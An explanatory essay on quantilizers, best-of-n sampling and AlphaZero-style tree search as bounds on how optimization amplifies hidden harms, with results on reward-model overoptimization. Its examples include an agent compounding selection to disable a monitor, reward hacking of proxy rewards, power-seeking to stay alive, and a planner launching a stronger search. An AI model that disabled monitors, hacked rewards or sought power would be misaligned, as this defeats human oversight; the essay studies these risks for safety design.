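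No action then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If the base policy causes an average harm of h that the utility function leaves out, and this harm is never negative, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most

h / q

With q = 0.01, the harm can be up to 100 times the base policy's harm, h. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use the formula in reverse, setting q to h/r to keep the expected harm below r.

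Taylor also proved that quantilizing achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy with the same limit on how much more likely an action can become than under the base policy. This limit matters because, as *When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) explains, any strategy that makes some action much more likely than the base policy does is vulnerable to a hidden harm concentrated on that action.

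### Choosing the best of n samples

A planner that draws n independent plans from a base policy and takes the best one has a similar bound. It can choose only a plan it has drawn, and a plan with probability p under the base policy appears among the draws with probability at most np. The expected hidden harm is therefore at most n times that of the base policy. With 800 samples, the bound is the same as for a quantilizer with q = 1/800.

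The quantilizer gets slightly more utility for the same bound. With q = 0.01, its choice is at the 99.5th percentile on average, while the best of 100 samples is at the 99th.

Research on language models usually measures the distance from the base policy by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The common formula for the best of n samples is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.7 for n = 800. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is only an upper bound. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n becomes. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below 1, so that the same response rarely appears twice.

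A small KL divergence is a weaker safeguard than the n-fold bound. A policy that raises the probability of a disaster from one in a billion to 1% can have a KL divergence of only 0.15. The formula gives a higher value, 0.19, for choosing the best of two samples, even though doing so at most doubles the probability of any disaster.

### Repeated choices

An agent that takes the best of n samples at each of T successive decisions can make a particular sequence of choices up to n^T times as likely as it is under the base policy the agent samples from. Suppose disabling a monitor takes five unusual steps, and the base policy takes each of them with probability 1%. The base policy then disables the monitor once in 10 billion runs on average. If a wrong objective favours every step, an agent that takes the best of 100 samples at each step disables it in about 10% of runs.

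The bound is much better when the harms are separate. If the base policy's expected harm at each step is at most h, whatever has happened before, the total expected harm is at most Tnh.

Sampling complete plans also avoids the compounding. The best of 100 five-step plans has at most a 1 in 100 million chance of disabling the monitor. But an agent following a fixed plan can't respond to what happens along the way, and if it replans after each step, as tree search normally does, the compounding comes back.

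MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) addresses this by applying quantilization to whole policies, with an unknown penalty in the reward instead of an unknown harm. The post gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finite MDPs, but the problems that need tree search often have too many states to list.

### AlphaZero's rule and its prior

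The n-fold bound doesn't cover tree search, which uses the results of earlier simulations to choose later ones instead of drawing plans independently. UCT tries every action at the root at least once, including actions a person would almost never take.

AlphaZero's rule appears more promising, because its visit counts approximately maximize value minus a penalty for departing from the prior. But the penalty's weight shrinks as the search budget grows. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* gives a formula for this weight that is roughly c/√N, where N is the number of simulations. With two actions and c = 1, the weight falls from 0.035 after 800 simulations to 0.0035 after 80,000.

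Suppose a harmful action has a prior of 1% and a harmless one has 99%. Under a wrong objective, the harmful action is worth 0.7 and the harmless one 0.5, and every simulation returns these values. The search first tries the harmful action after about 2,700 simulations. It then uses every simulation on that action for a long time, so the harmful action has the most visits after about 5,400. An agent that plays the most visited action therefore chooses the harmless action with 800 simulations and the harmful one with 80,000.

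The protection at 800 simulations comes from the search never trying the harmful action. Once the search has found the action's value, the penalty does little to limit the action's probability. Even if the penalty's weight stayed at 0.1 at every budget, the exact solution would give the harmful action a probability of 51%. The penalty KL(P, y) is large mainly when the policy gives very low probability to actions that are likely under the prior, and it rises little when the policy gives high probability to an action that is rare under the prior. With the divergence reversed to KL(y, P) and the same weight, the harmful action's probability would be 7%.

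All of this assumes that the prior gives harmful actions a low probability in every state the search reaches. Taylor's base policy stays fixed, but AlphaZero trains its prior to predict the search's visit counts. If one search gives a harmful action half its visits, training moves the prior for that action towards 50%, and the next search can find it within a few simulations. UCT has a similar pull, but towards choosing all actions equally often, which would not count as a trusted policy. This pull also fades as the budget grows.

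### Experiments with imperfect rewards

Experiments with language models have measured the effects of stronger selection. In these experiments, a proxy reward model scores the responses and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Researchers often use a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, so that they can compare the proxy's scores with a measure closer to the truth.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They found that too much optimization eventually lowered the gold score, and fitted the gain from best-of-n sampling with the formula

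d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence

and α and β depend on the proxy. Under this formula, the gain disappears at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If it peaks at 2, or about 19 samples, it is gone at 8, or about 8,100 samples. Reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the responses and to over-optimize them.

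Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions the true reward has at most one turning point as the number of samples n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that taking more samples always becomes harmful.

In one experiment, a model wrote 60,000 responses to a single prompt. The proxy was correct except among its highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. The experiment compared best-of-n sampling with a softer rule that draws one of the n responses at random, favoring those with higher proxy scores. Even when the proxy was wrong only for the top 5% of responses, the softer rule achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n, starting at about 50 samples.

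The second experiment used small proxies trained on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold model, sometimes with 25% label noise. The proxies scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell, a suitable number of samples or a softer selection avoided the fall. If a proxy always conflicts with the true reward, it is best not to select at all.

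Later work confirms the pattern and looks for ways around it:

- *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested best-of-n sampling on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. A variant based on pessimism, a principle from reinforcement learning that discounts uncertain estimates, kept improving.
- Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by how often a response wins a comparison instead of by average reward. Best-of-n sampling remains open to reward hacking by this measure, but they propose a variant that provably eliminates it.
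- Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on feedback from a gold model with 70 billion. Their scaling law explains 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and it held for best-of-n sampling as well as for a method that reweights the whole distribution.

These results support the idea that moderate selection can beat strong selection when the reward is wrong. But they concern single responses from a fixed model, and a planner that searches through sequences of actions could find different exploits. The gold models are also imperfect substitutes for human judgment, so the point at which people would judge that more selection makes responses worse may be different.

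### Why a small budget is an unreliable limit

A budget of 800 simulations limits how many plans a planner examines, but not how extreme they are. If a better network raises the probability of sampling an exploit from one in a million to 1%, the chance that it appears at least once in 800 independent samples rises from 0.08% to 99.97%.

Some undesirable behaviour doesn't require strong search. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) study agents whose choices change when someone changes their goals. In one example, Pac-Man can die at once or survive and reach either a cherry or an apple. For every utility function that makes death the best outcome, swapping death's value with the cherry's gives a function that makes survival best, and swapping it with the apple's gives another. Most goals therefore favour staying alive, which also keeps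 more options open.

The same tendency appears in many agents that don't maximize anything. An agent that picks one of the three outcomes at random survives two-thirds of the time. The result describes a tendency across many possible goals and doesn't predict what an agent with one particular goal will do. A base policy that rarely seeks power could counteract this tendency.

Search budgets also tend to grow, since more search usually improves measured performance. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million under the base policy, 80,000 samples will include it 8% of the time, and 8 million will include it almost every time. Tests at the smaller budget may not reveal the exploit. Demski and Garrabrant call this extremal Goodhart, where a proxy works well on ordinary options and fails only when strong optimization reaches unusual ones.

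A small budget helps only if good plans are much easier to find than exploits. If 1% of plans are good and one in a million is an exploit, 500 samples include a good plan 99% of the time and an exploit 0.05% of the time. If good plans and exploits are equally rare, no budget reliably finds a good plan without also finding an exploit. This may be true of tasks that require original solutions, since a search that finds an original plan can also find a new exploit.

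A smaller search budget can make an agent more dangerous when safe plans are rare. Suppose only one plan in 1,000 avoids a serious harm, and the objective correctly penalizes that harm. A planner with 100 samples finds a safe plan 10% of the time, while one with 5,000 finds one 99% of the time. Quantilizers have a related weakness, because the bound h/q is of little use if the base policy already does a lot of harm.

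A weak planner may also find a way to use a stronger one. If it has access to a computer, starting a larger search may be an easy and highly rated plan. Arbital raises this problem for agents that accept any good enough result, since building a maximizer is one way to get such a result. A quantilizer avoids delegating to a maximizer if its base policy rarely does so. Demski and Garrabrant object that a quantilizer has no particular reason to preserve its own method when it modifies itself or builds another agent.

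### Deliberate limits

Designers can limit how much search raises any plan's probability, regardless of the compute budget. A planner could draw 100,000 plans from the base policy, rank them, and pick one at random from the best 1,000. No plan would then be more than 100 times as likely as under the base policy, whereas taking the single best plan could make an exploit up to 100,000 times as likely. If the planner always picks at random from the top 1%, drawing more samples only makes the ranking more precise, so faster hardware doesn't weaken the bound.

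This guarantee depends on the randomness. Carey points out that an agent whose objective penalizes unusual actions can still settle on a single action, which may have unlimited hidden harm. The same applies to a program that uses AlphaZero's rule and always plays the most visited move.

Khalaf and colleagues instead use measurements to choose how strongly to select. Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the point where further selection stops helping. This works when a slow but reliable judge can score the sample. It can't account for exploits that are missing from the sample, and designers would have to repeat the calibration after changing the model or the task.

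Aspiration-based designs avoid maximization from the start. *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* argues that safety researchers should put much more effort into agents that don't maximize an objective function, partly because there may be no objective function that adequately captures moral behaviour.

The unsolved problem for quantilizers is finding a base policy whose average harm is known to be small. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes them as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. Carey shows that they are the right choice only under certain assumptions. If hidden harm has a known limit, full optimization or imitation of the base policy can give a better guarantee. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard rare actions with enormous hidden benefits. Even when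 the hidden effects are purely harmful, quantilizing beats imitation only if the base policy fairly often takes actions much better than its average.
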